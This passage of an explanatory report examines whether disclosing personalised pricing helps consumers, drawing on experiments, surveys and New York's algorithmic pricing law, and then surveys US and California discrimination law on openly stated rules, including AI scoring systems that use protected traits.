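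The argument is stronger against a prominent notice that gives the basis for the price, which is what the FTC proposes. Suppose a customer sees that her $10 monthly subscription reflects her "estimated willingness to pay", assumes she is being overcharged and switches to a rival that charges $12. She has noticed the disclosure and acted on it, and she now pays $2 more a month. She might not regret switching, because she may prefer to pay more to a company that keeps no profile of her. But a regulator that justifies disclosure by the money it saves customers would have to count the extra $2 as a loss.

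### Refusing to buy in order to lower the price

Some people can use information about a pricing rule to get a better deal from the same seller. Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, tested this by offering to sell people a $10 Walmart gift card in each of up to four rounds. Participants had $10 to spend or keep in each round, and a random 10% of them received the outcome of one randomly chosen round. The analysis covers 1,207 American adults who had passed a comprehension test.

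Everyone saw a price of $7 in the first round. After that, the price rose by $1 each time a participant bought the card and fell by $1 each time they refused it. A woman who values the card at $9 and plays three rounds would gain $9 minus the price each time she buys and nothing each time she refuses.

| Her choices | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy every time | Pays $7, gains $2 | Pays $8, gains $1 | Pays $9, gains $0 | $3 |
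| Refuse once, then buy twice | Refuses $7 | Pays $6, gains $3 | Pays $7, gains $2 | $5 |
| Refuse twice, then buy | Refuses $7 | Refuses $6 | Pays $5, gains $4 | $4 |

She does better to refuse a price of $7 in the first round, because she gives up $2 then but pays $2 less in each of the next two rounds. A second refusal would cost her more than it saves. In the last round she has no reason to refuse any price below $9, because there is no later price to lower. Only one round could pay out, so her expected winnings were much smaller than these totals, but the best choices were the same.

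Participants learned that a round was their last only when they reached it, so Porat could compare people who knew they were seeing their final price with people in the same round who expected to continue. If those who expected to continue bought less often, some of them were probably trying to lower the next price.

Three of the seven groups also had to pass through a screen with a notice, printed in bold, that their decision to buy or refuse "might affect the price that the algorithm will offer you" in later rounds. The median participant spent 24 seconds on that screen, and 96% correctly answered a question about the notice. The notice identified the factor that mattered but not whether buying would raise or lower the price, so it was not quite a full disclosure of the rule. Participants could work out the direction once they saw the price move.

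In the second round, 45% of participants who knew it was their last round bought the card, compared with 25% of those who expected to continue and had received the notice but no other help. Porat reports a difference of 20.5 percentage points and finds clear evidence that disclosure increases strategic refusals.

However, most of that difference would have existed without the notice. In the two groups that received no notice but also expected to continue, only 31% and 27% bought the card. The rate among people who had read the notice was about 2 to 6 percentage points lower. Participants in the two groups without a notice had apparently learned much of the same lesson by watching the price.

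Reading the notice made no detectable difference in the first round, before anyone had seen a price change. This matters for things people rarely buy, because a traveller who books one hotel a year has few chances to learn how her choices affect the price, even if she reads every notice.

Strategic refusals also have a cost. Among participants who had read the notice and saw a second-round price no higher than the card was worth to them, 55% refused to buy, compared with 24% among people in their final round without a notice. Refusing a good price pays off only if a better one follows, and Porat's algorithm always lowered the price after a refusal. A real seller could change its rule once it realised customers were holding out.

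Two of the groups that read the notice could also control their data. One could choose before buying whether the algorithm could use that round's decision, and the other could delete the decision afterwards. Participants tended to let the algorithm record their refusals but hide their purchases, which would have raised the price if recorded. This let them buy the card at a good price without paying more for it in the next round. New York's label tells customers that their data is used but gives them no comparable control over it.

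### Guessing which data matter

Porat's participants only had to work out the effect of one decision. Bó and colleagues made the connection between data and price harder to see. They sold participants a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5 and told them that a statistical model would use their survey answers to set each person's price.

One group answered ten questions about risk, such as what they would do if an investment lost 14% of its value. They could fairly easily guess that a cautious answer would suggest a low willingness to pay for a gamble. Another group rated ten film genres. These ratings can carry similar information, since people who enjoy horror films are more likely to seek thrills. But few people would think of that while rating films.

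The researchers compared the answers with those of earlier participants, who were paid a fixed amount and had nothing to gain by lying. Answers differed significantly on seven of the ten risk questions and two of the ten film questions. The risk group managed to lower the model's prediction of their willingness to pay. The film group did not, so they faced higher prices than the risk group.

Participants could also pay a fee to hide their answers and receive an anonymous price. The film group did this less often, and more of its members failed to do it when it would have saved them money. They seem to have underestimated how much a list of favourite films could reveal.

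Both groups knew exactly which of their data a model was using, but only the people who could guess how their answers affected the price benefited from knowing. Disclosing the rule would have given the others that missing information, at least if the model was simple enough to describe in a few sentences. For a model that combines thousands of purchases, a complete and accurate account of the rule could still be useless to a shopper.

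Explanations can even lead people to make worse decisions. Bó and colleagues cite an experiment by Hagenbach and Salas, published in 2024, in which participants could hide some of their answers to stop an algorithm from inferring another. Participants who received an explanation of the algorithm did worse at choosing what to hide.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments put people in very different positions, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

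| Experiment | How people met the disclosure | What they learned | What they chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops in Dublin and Santiago | While shopping, in the retailer's tab | Their data affected the price | Purchases, some of them real | No detectable effect on buying |
| Imagined hotel booking | Before choosing a hotel | How their price compared with others' | Stated intentions | Flattering words made booking more attractive |
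| Gift card | On a screen they had to pass | Their purchases could affect later prices | Purchases with a chance of payment | More refusals after the first round |
| Lottery ticket | In the instructions | Their survey answers set the price | Survey answers, privacy and a purchase | Lower prices only when the link was easy to guess |

Between 80% and 89% of the Dutch students who had read a notice about hotel prices could later say what it was, while at most 38% of shoppers in Dublin recalled a notice at all. The students read the notice before they began choosing, whereas the shoppers had products and prices to look at. The gift-card results concern what people do with information once they have it, and Porat warns that the results are not evidence about whether people read disclosures.

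People may also say they would avoid a seller but still buy from it when they need something. This is one reason to give the hotel experiment less weight than the experiments with money at stake. But even in those experiments, participants may be more likely to notice a disclosure than ordinary shoppers are. The gift-card participants had an incentive to study the price and few distractions on the screen, unlike people doing their weekly shopping.

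Whether people can act on a notice also depends on its content. Shoppers in Dublin who read the weaker notice could not tell from it whether to stay in that tab or leave, because personalisation raised some prices and lowered others, so they had to compare the two shops themselves. Gift-card participants learned something they could use without finding another seller.

### Acting on age and acting on shopping habits

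The gift-card price depended on a choice that people could easily make differently, but few real pricing factors are like that. Suppose a 70-year-old reads and understands the rule in version A of the grocery subscription, which charges people more from the age of 60. She can look for another seller or ask her daughter to take out the subscription, but refusing to buy this month won't lower her own price next month, because the price depends on her age.

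Version C looks more like Porat's experiment, because a weekly shopper who knows the rule can stop ordering for a month to bring the price down from $14 to $10. If she keeps her subscription that month, she saves $4 on the next bill but pays for deliveries she doesn't use. If she can cancel and rejoin, the tactic is cheaper, but she still has to get her groceries some other way. The price returns to $14 once she resumes weekly orders.

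So customers' control over how often they order doesn't by itself make version C's higher price avoidable. A customer with a car and a supermarket nearby could skip a month without much trouble, but a housebound customer who relies on the deliveries may be no more able to order less often than to change her age.

Even the customer with a car needs more than a disclosure of use. A notice that her price depends on her past purchases would put her closer to the position of Porat's participants, but they learned which way the rule worked by watching the price change. If she has always ordered every week, her price may never have changed, and she might reasonably guess that loyal customers pay less.

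### Effects on the firm

Disclosure might benefit customers who never read it if it makes firms behave better. Blösser and Weihrauch found that naming the data can reduce sales, so a firm might drop a factor it would be embarrassed to print. A few journalists or competitors could create that pressure even if ordinary shoppers ignored the notice. The pressure would be weaker under New York's law, because a firm can comply without naming any factor. Firms could also learn to soften customers' reaction. Blösser and Weihrauch propose a way for companies that explain their prices first to do this while complying with the law.

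There is also evidence that disclosure can make the people who disclose behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Each participant received a recommendation from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was too high, which gave them a conflict of interest.

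Advisers with this conflict recommended higher values, and even higher values when they had to disclose it. The people they advised discounted the recommendations somewhat, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their estimates were less accurate than without disclosure.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate more because she expects the other person to discount her advice. Or she may feel less obliged to be fair to someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A manager who approves a pricing rule could similarly reason that customers have seen the label, so whatever they agree to pay is their own responsibility.

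The experiment involved individual advisers and jars of coins, so it can't establish that retailers will raise prices after they display a label. Retailers also have to think about competitors, lawyers and their reputation. But the experiment does undermine the assumption that disclosure can't harm customers. A regulator that wants to know whether a label works should therefore check whether prices change, as well as what shoppers remember.

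### What people want

Most Dutch adults want to be told about personalised pricing, but many of them also want it banned. For *Does everyone have a price?*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) surveyed representative samples of Dutch adults in April and November 2016. In the first survey, of 1,233 people, almost 80% agreed that online shops should have to inform customers if they charge different people different prices for the same product, and more than 72% thought such practices should be prohibited.

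Since the same people answered both questions, about half of them or more must have supported both a duty to disclose and a prohibition. Popular support for disclosure is therefore not evidence that people would accept personalised pricing once shops disclosed it. People might want a label as second-best to a ban, or want to know which shops to avoid.

More than 80% of respondents considered the practice unacceptable and unfair to some extent. When the question described it as a discount based on online behaviour, around 65% still found it unacceptable, and it hardly mattered whether they or someone else got the discount. Respondents were also somewhat more worried about not noticing price adjustments than about paying more than other people. Disclosure would address the worry about not noticing, as long as they saw the disclosure.

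These answers were partly abstract, because 57% of respondents said they had never experienced online price discrimination. In the second survey, 1,202 people judged fifteen specific examples, and their opinions varied much more. Supermarket discounts for loyalty-card holders were the most accepted, with 44% finding them acceptable or very acceptable and 12% finding them unacceptable or very unacceptable. The least accepted example was a hotel website that charged Apple computer users more, which 2% found acceptable and 77% found unacceptable.

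Openness may explain part of this gap, since customers sign up for a loyalty card and can see the discount. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because people are also used to loyalty cards, and the type of computer a customer uses seems to have nothing to do with the price of a hotel room. Familiarity can also hide similarities between the two practices, since a supermarket can use a loyalty card to build a detailed profile of a customer and set personalised prices.

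The Dutch surveys are ten years old, but more recent American reports also describe distrust. In April 2026, the American Economic Liberties Project (2026), which campaigns against corporate power, held focus groups in which participants saw surveillance pricing as further exploitation on top of the rising cost of living. Focus groups can't show how common such views are, and the organization has an interest in the result.

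The Associated Press story *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026), on ABC News, describes shoppers as angry and confused. Some social media posts falsely suggested that the electronic shelf labels Walmart plans to install would scan people's faces or phones to set individual prices. Walmart's chief executive responded that the company prices "the product, not the person". A disclosure shown only beside personalised prices could help correct such rumours, but only if shoppers trusted that prices without it were not personalised.

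### The missing evidence from New York

Researchers can test disclosure outside the laboratory in New York, because many businesses there had to start displaying the same sentence at the same time. In the month the law took effect, *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law* (Nguyen, 2025) discussed ways to study pricing under it. As of early December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published any field study of the disclosure's effects. It is therefore unknown how many New Yorkers notice the disclosure, whether it changes what they buy and whether they pay less because of it.

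Researchers could help answer those questions by comparing how one retailer's sales and prices changed in New York after November 2025 with how they changed in a state that had no label. They would also need to know which customers received higher prices and which received discounts, because an unchanged average could hide gains for some people and losses for others. Retailers hold most of that information.

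Such a study would also have to check that customers could see the label. On 8 January 2026, the New York Attorney General wrote to Instacart about reported differences between shoppers' prices and about the company's compliance with the Act. According to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, a law firm's account of the Act, the Attorney General suggested in the letter that Instacart's disclosures at the time may not have been "clear and conspicuous".

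## How do courts treat a rule that openly names a protected trait?

A disclosure can matter in court even if no customer reads it, because a written rule is evidence of how an organisation treats people. In US discrimination law, this evidence usually works against the organisation. If the rule names a protected trait, the people it disadvantages don't have to prove a hidden motive, and the organisation has few defences. The leading cases concern jobs and university places rather than prices.

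### A written rule as evidence

People who suspect discrimination rarely have a written rule to point to. When there is no such rule, US courts often use a three-step test named after a 1973 case, *McDonnell Douglas*. Suppose the grocery firm turns down a qualified 58-year-old who applied to drive a delivery van. She first presents facts that suggest discrimination, such as that the firm kept looking for drivers after rejecting her. The firm then offers a lawful reason, such as a poor interview. Finally, she must show that this reason is a pretext, although the firm holds most of the evidence about its own decision.

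She could skip those steps if the firm had a written policy against hiring drivers over 55. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Thurston* (1985) concerned a policy of this kind. A federal rule barred people from flying as captains once they turned 60, but still let them work as flight engineers, who monitored the aircraft's systems. TWA let a captain who lost his post for another reason, such as a medical problem, take the job of a less senior flight engineer, while a captain who lost it by turning 60 could only bid for a vacancy.

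The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects workers aged 40 or over, did not require TWA to let any captain transfer. But once TWA gave some captains this privilege, it could not deny it to others because of their age. Under the airline's policy, a captain's options depended on his age. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the policy as direct evidence of discrimination and held that the *McDonnell Douglas* test did not apply.

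TWA's good faith reduced the damages it owed, but its policy was still discriminatory. Workers can recover double damages under the ADEA only if the violation is "willful", meaning the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded the possibility. The U.S. Supreme Court found that TWA's managers had made a reasonable effort to find out whether their retirement plan was legal, so the captains could not recover double damages.

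### When the group average is accurate

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required women to pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary. Men and women with the same age, seniority and salary received equal monthly pensions, but women's pensions cost more because women lived longer on average. The rule was explicit, and both sides accepted the statistics behind it.

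In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that requiring women to contribute more than men to a pension fund, because women live longer on average, violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work. Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. These women would have taken home less pay throughout their careers and received nothing extra in return. The department could not know in advance which women they were, but the Court held that even a true generalisation about a group does not justify disadvantaging a member to whom it does not apply.

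The department argued that without the surcharge, men would subsidise women. The Court replied that pooling risks always involves subsidies. Healthy workers help pay for the medical care of less healthy ones, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. In the Court's view, only habit made one subsidy seem less fair than another.

The department also argued that it had charged women for longevity rather than for being women. This argument failed because the department had used only sex to predict how long anyone would live. It had not considered smoking, for example, which the Court thought might explain a significant part of the gap between men and women. The department also could not rely on the higher cost of women's pensions, because Title VII contains no cost defence.

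The women won the case but did not get refunds. The Court thought conscientious pension administrators could have believed the practice was lawful, and that large retroactive awards might harm others who depended on the funds. It also left employers free to set aside equal contributions for everyone and let each retiree buy the best pension on the open market.

### A warning and a ban at a battery factory

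The U.S. Supreme Court's *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991) describes two policies that Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer, adopted on women's exposure to lead, which can harm a fetus. Under the 1977 policy, the company advised women who expected to have children not to choose jobs that exposed them to lead, but left the decision to them. Any woman who wanted such a job had to sign a statement that the company had told her about the risk. The company wrote at the time that it would seem to be illegal discrimination to treat every woman who could become pregnant as though she would.

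In 1982, after eight employees had become pregnant while they had high levels of lead in their blood, the company responded by excluding all women from jobs with lead exposure unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. The company stated both policies openly, but only the 1977 policy gave women information they could use to make a choice.

The lower courts treated the ban as a neutral rule with unequal effects because the company wanted to protect children. That let the company use the "business necessity" defence, which is easier to establish, and it won. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the ban applied only to women, despite evidence that lead also harms men's reproductive systems. It held that whether a policy explicitly discriminates depends on its terms, not on why the employer adopted it.

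The workers who sued show how badly the rule fitted individuals. Elsie Nason, a 50-year-old divorcee, lost pay when the company transferred her away from lead. Donald Penney wanted to become a father and asked for leave to lower his lead level, but the company refused. Mary Craig could avoid the ban only by being sterilised, which she did to keep her job. Her case is a reason to be careful about treating a disclosed rule as acceptable whenever people can avoid it.

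The U.S. Supreme Court did consider disclosure when it addressed Johnson Controls' fear that children harmed by lead might sue the company. The Court thought an employer would be unlikely to be liable if it fully informed women of the risk and did not act negligently. Warning women could therefore help the company defend itself in an injury lawsuit, but announcing the ban could not protect it from a lawsuit over the ban itself. The 1977 policy also treated women differently, by requiring a signature only from them, but the Court did not have to decide whether that policy was discriminatory.

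### The defences that remain

An employer that uses an explicit rule can still argue that the trait is a "bona fide occupational qualification", or BFOQ. Title VII allows this defence for sex, religion and national origin, but not for race, and only where the qualification is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the particular business. The U.S. Supreme Court read the defence narrowly in *Johnson Controls*, requiring that the trait affect a person's ability to do the job and that the job requirement relate to the essence of the business.

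The Court contrasted the battery factory with a men's maximum-security prison. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), it had allowed a state to hire only men as guards in contact with prisoners, because it believed a woman's presence could endanger others if violence broke out, and maintaining security was the essence of a guard's job. But the Court did not let the employer use sex as a proxy for strength, even though it might be a fairly accurate one. Danger to the woman herself was not enough either, because she could decide whether to accept it. Johnson Controls could not show that excluding fertile women protected the essence of the job, because they made batteries as well as anyone else.

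The ADEA has its own BFOQ defence, which courts read just as narrowly. It also has a cost defence for employee benefits, which has no equivalent in *Manhart*. The *Brief for the Respondent* by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, explains that an employer may give an older worker a smaller benefit if it spends at least as much on that worker as on a younger one. If $500 a year buys less life insurance for a 60-year-old than for a 30-year-old, an employer that spends $500 on each can openly give the 60-year-old less cover. The ADEA protects only people aged 40 or over, so it also leaves employers free to treat a 25-year-old worse than a 50-year-old because of age.

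The constitutional test for a public body's rule depends on the trait it names. A government that classifies people by race must meet "strict scrutiny", which requires it to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) explains that courts apply a less demanding test, "intermediate scrutiny", to gender. The standard for age is more lenient still.

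### Rules that name something correlated with a trait

Employers often sort people by something that correlates with a protected trait. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he reached the ten years of service required for a pension. He argued that this was age discrimination because workers with long service tend to be older.

The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that age and years of service are separate, so an employer can act on one while ignoring the other. A 35-year-old who joined a company at 22 has 13 years of service, while a 60-year-old who joined last year has one. Firing someone to stop him from qualifying for a pension breaks a different law, but it isn't age discrimination just because years of service correlate with age. The Court added that using pension status as a stand-in for age would be age discrimination.

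*Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC* (2008) was a closer case, because the rule did mention age. Kentucky let police officers and others in hazardous jobs retire at 55 with five years of service, or at any age after 20 years. If a worker became disabled before qualifying either way, the state calculated the pension as if they had worked extra years. It added only the years needed to reach age 55 or 20 years of service, up to the number the person had actually worked. Workers who became disabled at 55 or later received no extra years.

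The EEOC compared workers who each had ten years of service and final pay of $50,000.

| Age when disabled | Years of service credited | Annual pension |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or younger | 20 | $25,000 |
| 50 | 15 | $18,750 |
| 55 or older | 10 | $12,500 |

The agency sued after Charles Lickteig, a sheriff's department employee, applied for disability retirement at 61 and learned that he was too old for it. It argued that the plan's terms disadvantaged older workers because of their age, and that this was enough to prove discrimination unless the state could establish a defence.

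The Supreme Court ruled against the EEOC by five votes to four. The majority held that Kentucky's pension plan treated workers differently because of their pension status, which depended only partly on age. Kentucky wanted to give disabled workers roughly the pension they would have had if they had stayed healthy until they could retire, and workers over 55 could already retire. In such cases, the EEOC would have to show that age itself had motivated the difference. The majority said it was not changing the general principle that an explicitly age-based policy proves differential treatment by age. The dissenters thought the Kentucky plan was such a policy.

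The dissenters in *Kentucky* had a strong point, since the plan explicitly used age to set different pensions for a 61-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same service and pay. The best explanation for the different results in *Manhart* and *Kentucky* is that the Los Angeles department used sex to predict something about each woman, while Kentucky used age to calculate how far each worker was from retirement, without assuming anything about older workers' health or ability.

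The two age discrimination rulings limit how much a worker can rely on an employer's openness to prove discrimination. If an employer announces that it will dismiss its longest-serving workers, most of them may be over 50, but the announcement does not prove age discrimination. A worker would need evidence that the employer was using length of service to target older people, or would have to challenge the rule's unequal effects.

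### Does the law reward concealment?

A secret age rule is just as illegal as a written one, but workers are less likely to discover and prove it. Suppose an employer with an open age rule is certain to lose a lawsuit and pay $1 million. If it hides the rule and workers find out, a court might find the violation wilful and double the damages to $2 million. Even then, the secret rule costs the employer less on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%. Because explicit discrimination is easy to prove, the employer has a good reason to drop an open rule, but an employer determined to discriminate has a reason to hide the rule instead.

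In that example, the law forbids both rules, but one is hard to detect. Two Supreme Court decisions of 23 June 2003, both concerning the University of Michigan, raised a harder problem because the Court struck down an open racial preference and upheld a less open one.

The University of Michigan's undergraduate college scored applicants on a 150-point scale, with 100 points usually enough for admission. It automatically gave 20 points to Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants, whom it classed as underrepresented minorities, but at most five points for extraordinary artistic talent. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court found this unconstitutional because the college did not consider what each applicant would contribute to a diverse student body.

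The university's law school read each file as a whole and treated race as one possible advantage among many, with no fixed value. It aimed to enroll a "critical mass" of minority students. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the policy by five votes to four, stressing that the school reviewed applicants individually and awarded no "mechanical, predetermined" bonuses.

Race still had a large effect at the law school. An expert testified that the school had admitted 35% of underrepresented minority applicants in 2000, and predicted that it would have admitted only 10% if it had ignored race. These students' share of the entering class would have fallen from 14.5% to 4%. A FindLaw commentary on the two rulings observed that, by their logic, even a very small fixed bonus is worse than a much larger unquantified advantage. An applicant probably cares more about whether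 race will affect the decision than about whether its weight is expressed as a number.

In their *Gratz* dissents, Justices Souter and Ginsburg defended the college partly because it was open about considering race. Souter did not see what was wrong with giving a relevant characteristic a stated value, since the law school's staff also had to give race some weight. Applicants could also earn 20 points for athletic ability or socioeconomic disadvantage. He compared the points with "percentage plans", under which a state university admits the top students from every high school. Because many schools are largely segregated, these plans can produce a racially diverse class without mentioning race. Souter accepted that they were constitutional but thought they suffered from "deliberate obfuscation". He objected to a constitutional test in which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball".

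Ginsburg predicted that universities would try to maintain their minority enrolment whether or not they could do so openly. If the Court banned open preferences, universities might encourage applicants to write about their cultural traditions, and teachers might emphasise a student's background in recommendations. She thought a fully disclosed programme was better than reaching similar numbers "through winks, nods, and disguises".

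The majority answered Ginsburg in a footnote, calling it remarkable to suggest that universities would pursue these programmes even if the programmes were unconstitutional. It also accused her of wanting to change the Constitution to suit the universities instead of requiring them to obey it. Ginsburg replied that the Constitution, properly interpreted, already allowed officials to respond openly to the continuing importance of race. She preferred candid policies to other constitutionally permissible ones.

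Openness is a good reason to prefer one of two lawful policies that have the same effects. It does not make an unlawful policy lawful, and Ginsburg did not claim that it did. The majority's answer to her prediction is weaker, because the lawful alternative that the Court approved the same day in 2003 was harder for outsiders to inspect.

The two programmes differed in flexibility as well as openness. A law school admissions officer who read a whole file could decide that an unusual life story mattered more than race, whereas the college's index capped the value of such a story in advance. It is hard to know how often officers did this, because the law school published no weights.

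Chief Justice Rehnquist, who wrote the *Gratz* majority opinion, dissented in *Grutter* and used admissions figures to argue that the law school's stated goal of a "critical mass" of minority students was a sham. Black applicants made up 9.7% of applicants and 9.4% of those admitted in 1995, and 7.3% and 7.1% in 1999, which looked to him like an attempt to match the applicant pool. In one range of grades and test scores in 2000, the school admitted all 12 Black applicants but only two of the 12 Hispanic applicants. The majority responded that the minority share of each class varied too much for a quota.

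Opponents of racial preferences also complained that the rulings rewarded concealment. Taylor's *The Affirmative Action Decisions* argued that the Court had struck down the college's "all-too-transparent" points while signalling to universities that they could protect racial preferences by hiding their nature and size. Taylor and Ginsburg disagreed about whether universities should consider race, but both expected the Court's approach to encourage universities to disguise how they used it.

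### What changed in 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the legal advantage that individual review had given universities. According to *The Goose and the Gander*, a commentary in the Texas Law Review, the Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers institutions that receive federal funds. The Court did not formally overrule *Grutter*, but the commentary notes that scholars and several justices thought the decision had the same effect.

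A university can therefore no longer defend a racial preference by showing that it gave race no numerical weight. In that respect, the ruling made the law treat open and unquantified preferences more equally. But it also removed the lawful, open preference that Ginsburg favoured, so a university that still wants a racial preference has more reason to disguise it.

Application essays show how hard it is to distinguish a disguised racial preference from fair consideration of an individual. According to a Federalist Society article, two federal agencies said in guidance issued after the ruling that universities could still consider how a student's experiences, including those linked to race, had shaped the student's life. They gave the example of an essay about overcoming racial prejudice. An admissions officer who admires one applicant's persistence is responding to something that person did,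 but another officer might use such essays to identify minority applicants and favour them all. That would be a disguised racial preference, but a rejected applicant would need evidence of how the officer had read the essays to prove it.

### When an AI system uses a protected trait as an input

Suppose the grocery firm uses an AI system to choose its delivery drivers. The system scores applicants out of 100 from 300 inputs, including sex, and rejects anyone who scores below 70. One woman scores 68. If the firm changes only the entry for her sex, she scores 71. In *Manhart*, the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether a person's treatment would have been different "but for that person's sex". The firm can answer that question more exactly here than it could for a human manager's decision, because it can rerun the system with only that input changed.

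The firm would have a weak defence under Title VII if it argued that sex was only one of 300 inputs. According to a FindLaw commentary, since Congress amended the law in 1991, an employer has discriminated if a protected trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also mattered. Suppose a second woman scores 52 and would score 55 as a man. The firm would have rejected her anyway, so it would not have to pay her damages, but a court could still order it to change its system and pay her lawyers' fees. Age claims are harder to win, because the Supreme Court requires workers to prove that the employer would have decided differently but for their age.

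The firm couldn't rely on the system's accuracy either, since accurate pension statistics didn't justify the employer's rule in *Manhart*. To use the BFOQ defence, it would have to show that sex affected a person's ability to drive the van, not merely that sex improved the system's predictions. Under the reasoning in *Johnson Controls*, it probably wouldn't matter that the firm meant no harm, or that the system had learned for itself how much weight to give sex.

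If the firm told applicants that its system considers sex, the rejected women would have much the same direct evidence that TWA's policy gave the captains. A bare disclosure of use, like New York's label, would give them almost none. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* claims that many AI systems are so opaque that it is impossible to detect whether they use protected traits. This is too strong for a trait entered as an input, because the developer can check the list of inputs and a court can order the firm to produce it. But an applicant who doesn't know that the system considers her sex is unlikely to sue.

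Developers can avoid creating this evidence by leaving the trait out. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, they tend to exclude race to comply with US law, but people disagree about which of the remaining inputs count as proxies for race. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a system that ignores sex when it recommends promotions but penalises employees who take more parental leave. Fagan says there is no clear legal test for using such variables.

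*Hazen Paper* helps with only part of this problem. If the grocery firm chose graduation year as an input because it wanted younger drivers, it would be using graduation year as a stand-in for age. But a model might favour recent graduates because they had stayed longer with the firm in the past, even if nobody at the firm wanted to exclude older people. The Court's distinction between acting on age and acting on something correlated with age is then hard to apply, because it depends on what the employer was trying to do.

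Developers sometimes use a protected trait to make a system less discriminatory. For example, a lender might find that its model underestimates how reliably Black borrowers repay loans and correct their scores upwards. Before the 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions*, the non-profit Partnership on AI warned that courts might see such an adjustment as a kind of point system and therefore as "algorithmic affirmative action". A developer of a university admissions system might then have argued that a complex model resembled the law school in *Grutter* more than the college in *Gratz*, because the model gave race no fixed weight. That argument would, oddly, have favoured systems that nobody could explain, and the 2023 ruling makes it much harder to sustain.

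The legal risk also depends on the trait and the setting. *Identities are not Interchangeable* criticises researchers for assuming the same methods suit every protected trait. A public body might be able to justify using gender in a system where it could not justify using race. Researchers who study age often divide people at an arbitrary threshold. A test that compares people above and below 60 could miss discrimination against workers in their forties and fifties, whom the ADEA also protects.

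Some legal scholars think developers can use race while building a system without discriminating. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, written before the 2023 ruling, argues that courts should ask whether a particular step treats anyone differently by race before asking whether the developer can justify it. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a related argument that using race to decide which other factors a system should consider is not necessarily disparate treatment. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies her argument to systems that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

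A developer might find that past arrests predict reoffending much less accurately for Black defendants than for white ones. She could then remove arrests from the system for everyone, so that two defendants with the same record would receive the same score whatever their race. Or she could have the system check each defendant's race and count arrests only for white defendants. Changing a defendant's recorded race could then change his score, which is what courts look for under the test in *Manhart*. Hellman's argument is therefore more persuasive when the developer removes arrests for everyone.

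*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* goes further and argues that eliminating differential treatment should not count as disparate treatment. According to the paper, Black defendants already receive higher risk scores because of their race, even from a system that has no record of their race. This is a serious moral argument for correcting the scores, but as a legal defence of an explicit racial adjustment it faces the same obstacle as Johnson Controls' policy, where the company's good purpose did not change what its rule required.

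While the law remains unsettled, developers have a reason to say little about using race to make their systems fairer. A hospital or lender that publishes how it did this gives potential opponents evidence that it considered race. One that never tested for racial gaps has no such evidence to disclose, even if its system treats Black patients or borrowers worse.

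## Is it lawful to advertise different prices or preferences for different groups?

Shops and websites often advertise discounts for particular groups, because a discount attracts only the customers who hear about it. California courts have decided several of the leading cases on such prices. The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act of 1959 gives everyone a right to "full and equal" treatment in all business establishments, whatever their sex, race, religion, disability or several other traits. Courts treat the listed traits as examples, so the Act also covers age, which it does not mention. But the Act forbids only "arbitrary" discrimination, and most disputes about prices are about what counts as arbitrary.

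### Ladies' nights

In the spring of 1979, a student named Dennis Koire visited several California car washes on "Ladies' Day" and asked to pay the women's price. According to the Daily Journal's *Hindsight 25 years ago*, one owner told him to come back wearing a skirt or with his mother driving. Koire also sued Jezebel's, a nightclub that admitted women free on "Ladies' Night" and charged men $2.

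In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that these discounts were unlawful, even though they were public and men who disliked them could go elsewhere. The businesses had argued that ladies' nights were profitable. The court replied that a restaurant might also make more money by excluding gay customers, or by serving only gay customers, but neither policy would be lawful as a result. Jezebel's said it was encouraging men and women to meet, but the court thought this was very different from the social goals behind other exceptions to the Act, such as the one for housing for the elderly.

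The court also rejected the businesses' argument that the discounts harmed nobody. Koire had paid more than women did only because he was a man, and the court thought such prices could reinforce stereotypes that harm both sexes. It gave the example of a Washington State ruling that had upheld a basketball team's ladies' night partly because women showed less interest in basketball. The law on advertised discounts therefore varied from state to state.

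Californian businesses kept holding ladies' nights, and in 1995 the state passed the Gender Tax Repeal Act, which explicitly bans charging people different prices for similar services because of their gender. The Act also requires certain businesses to disclose their prices and post a notice that they may not discriminate. These disclosures help customers enforce the ban but don't replace it. A business that fails to make them has 30 days after a written warning to correct the problem before it faces a $1,000 penalty.

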